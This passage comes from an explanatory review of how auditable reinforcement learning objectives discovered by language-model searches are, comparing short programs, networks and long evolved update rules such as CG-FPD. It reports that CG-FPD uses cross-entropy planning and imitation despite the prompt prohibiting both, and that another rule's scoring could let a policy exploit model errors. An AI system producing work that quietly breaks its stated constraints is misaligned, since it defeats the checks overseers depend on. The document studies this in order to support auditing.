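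Auditors can still check the signs of individual terms. The PPO winner for Hopper, a one-legged robot, contains an entropy term with its sign reversed, so it discourages the varied actions that the term normally encourages. The program still averaged 3,526, compared with 1,920 for standard PPO, so an auditor would have to read the code to find the reversed term and test the program to learn that it performs well.

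Li and colleagues also used their code to diagnose a disappointing result. On Ant, the search starting from their own SAC program gained only 1.4 percent. When they read the winning program, they found that three of its five functions were essentially unchanged, including the value loss, which still used the squared error. They concluded that the search had explored too little. They then ran a new search from a stronger program, and it gained 27.3 percent.

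The diagnosis is plausible but less certain than the paper suggests. The paper calls Ant's gain the smallest in the group, but a four-legged walking task gained only 0.9 percent and one driving task matched Ant's 1.4 percent. Both of those winning programs had changed extensively, so a lack of changes can't generally explain small gains. The paper is also unclear about which Ant winner kept the squared error. Its count of robust losses is meant to use the best program from either starting point, which on Ant would be the one that gained 27.3 percent. Even without reading any code, an engineer might try starting again from a stronger program.

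### Whole update rules

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson let language models write the entire update rule. They kept the policy network and its optimizer fixed and prohibited standard mechanisms, such as learning a value estimate from later estimates. Each candidate trained on five tasks with five seeds. One generation of candidates took about 30 hours on four GPUs, and each search ran for ten generations.

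In Goldie and colleagues' comparison, the search needed a known rule to start from. Sygkounas and colleagues removed that need by prompting for a completely new algorithm to get their first candidates. They also used newer language models. Rules evolved with GPT-5.2 reached a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69, while those from Claude 4.5 Opus reached only 0.37 to 0.47. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the results recombine existing mechanisms.

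The winner called CG-FPD trains a model of the environment, uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and teaches the policy to copy the first planned action. Its average was higher than PPO's on four of ten tasks, lower on four, and equal on two. Those scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, after a tuning stage that the paper describes only for the evolved rules.

Although the prompt prohibited cross-entropy methods and imitation learning, CG-FPD plans with a cross-entropy method and trains the policy by imitation. Anyone who prohibits something in a search, such as memory or an extra input, therefore has to check the result for it, which is fairly easy when the result is code.

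Deriving what CG-FPD rewards is much harder. The planner adds up predicted rewards, adds a bonus for predicted survival, and subtracts a penalty for inconsistent predictions. In the equations for a later experiment, it first rescales the rewards by subtracting their median and dividing by their typical spread. In MountainCar every step gives a reward of −1, so the rescaled reward is always zero. The survival bonus then favours plans that keep the episode going, but the episode ends when the car reaches the goal, so an auditor reading the equations would predict failure.

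CG-FPD averaged −105.8 on MountainCar, better than PPO's −128.1. The score uses the best of about 100 checkpoints from each run. That selection, an auxiliary loss or a tuned coefficient may have contributed to the result, but the published equations aren't enough to determine which did.

The other winner, DF-CWP-CP, scores each imagined step as

c · (predicted reward − λ_d · predicted termination) − λ_r · (1 − c),

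where c is the model's confidence in its own predictions. Sygkounas and colleagues say that low confidence counts against a step. Rearranging the formula shows that this holds only if the bracket is greater than −λ_r. Suppose λ_r is 0.5 and the bracket is −2. The step then scores −2 with full confidence and −0.5 with none, so the score favours a plan the model knows little about over one it knows to be bad. This could encourage useful exploration, or it could lead the policy to exploit errors in the model, which the confidence term was meant to prevent.

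An editable program also allows direct experiments. Sygkounas and colleagues added a learned estimate of long-term value to CG-FPD's planner and retrained agents on three tasks. Peak performance fell on all three, but results varied less between seeds. Making the same change to a finished neural objective would be much harder, because it would have no separate planning score to add a term to.

### How far the earlier audit methods reach

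Neither the five-function programs nor the whole update rules are available in full. Li and colleagues plan to release their code when their paper is accepted, and Sygkounas and colleagues describe their rules in prose and equations. Their exact length is unknown, but the published descriptions list most of what each rule stores from one step to the next.

| Rule | Size | What it carries forward | What an auditor can still do |
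|---|---|---|---|
| Drift penalty from o3-mini | 3 or 4 assignments | Nothing | Prove properties for every input |
| OPEN code from the Ant search | 15 assignments, 14 inputs | Six averages per weight, kept by the surrounding program | Test extreme inputs; check each factor |
| One robust value loss | One function | Two running averages | Prove the direction; plot the curve for fixed averages |
| Five-function program | Five functions | Shared store, plus schedules that depend on training progress | Check single terms; record which lines run |
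| CG-FPD | Planner, policy, three predictors and several auxiliary losses | The predictors' weights and an averaged copy of the policy | Check single terms; remove parts and retrain |
| DF-CWP-CP | Policy, three predictors and three confidence outputs | Those weights and two averaged copies of the policy | Check single terms; remove parts and retrain |

When an objective includes a schedule, its local incentive changes during training. In the winning objective for the simulated humanoid, an optimistic adjustment to the value target shrinks to zero as training goes on, leaving the same target as SAC. An audit of only the late behaviour would miss the adjustment. Training progress is effectively another input, so a plot of the objective has to include it.

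CG-FPD and DF-CWP-CP are written as code, but much of what they reward depends on networks whose weights aren't final before training starts. In one respect, this makes them harder to audit in advance than DiscoRL, whose released weights are fixed. For example, CG-FPD's incentive on a given example depends on what its predictors have learned by that point in the run. Ordinary rules such as DQN also depend on a learned estimate, but theory specifies what that estimate should approach.

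### Which form to ask for

Extra inputs and memory make both code and networks harder to audit, so a person commissioning a search should restrict them before choosing between the two. The performance entries below come from the few comparisons available, most of them on simulated robots and games.

| Form | Inputs and memory | What someone can prove | Performance lost | Who can check the result |
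|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short program | Few inputs; at most a few running averages | Properties for every input | Little with up to eight inputs, though a drift penalty in code did worse on the search tasks | Someone who can differentiate the formula |
| Network with one or two inputs | No memory | Whatever the structure guarantees | None found against a hand-written formula | Someone who can read a plot of its slope |
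| Constrained network | Few inputs to each part; no memory | The direction of every push | Little on the search task, but some learned losses did badly on language models | An engineer who can confirm the constraints |
| Distilled formula in place of its teacher | Two inputs worked; eight or more did not | Properties of the formula, which then apply to the training | Little with two inputs, severe with twenty | Someone who can differentiate the formula |
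| Long program | Many inputs; shared memory | Properties of single terms | Often better than standard rules, but many gains are within the noise | A programmer who also knows the training program |
| Large network with memory | Dozens of inputs; long memory | Very little | Probably the least when a rule needs many inputs | Testers, from samples and training runs |

Requiring readable code does not guarantee that a loss has a particular property, so a buyer who needs proof of one should make the search enforce it. For example, someone who wants a preference loss that never pushes a model towards the rejected answer can build that constraint into a network, as Alfano and colleagues did, or search over code and reject any candidate whose slope has the wrong sign. Testing the slope at ρ = 0 would have excluded DiscoPOP before it was used to train any model.

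A network with one or two inputs is a better choice than its reputation suggests if readers can work from plots, because its whole response fits on a page and they don't need a formula. It is less suitable if the rule will later be applied to inputs outside the plotted range, or if someone needs an exact turning point. A constrained network is better suited to inputs outside that range, but the size of its push there still has to be plotted.

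A distilled formula is useful for an audit mainly if it replaces the network in training. It then has to pass its own training tests, because a formula that closely matches the network's values can still get the sign of the gradient wrong. Fitting the formula requires no further agent training, and if it fails the tests, the buyer still has the network.

The performance lost by choosing a rule that is easier to audit is the hardest factor to estimate, but a buyer can measure it directly by running a search restricted to such rules and an unrestricted search several times each on the same tasks. If the difference is within the spread of repeated searches, there is no measured performance gain to justify the form that is harder to audit. If the unrestricted rule is clearly better, the next step is to find out which extra input or memory accounts for the gain. Adding only that part to the restricted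 rule may recover most of the performance and still leave a rule that can be plotted.

The choice also depends on who will read the result. A short formula is worth some loss of performance if outside reviewers will see it and have time to derive its slope. If the code will stay private, or if only engineers who run tests will use it, a small network with a good set of plots may work just as well. Readers of a long program need to know the trainer, because the same function can be active under SAC and unreachable under DQN.
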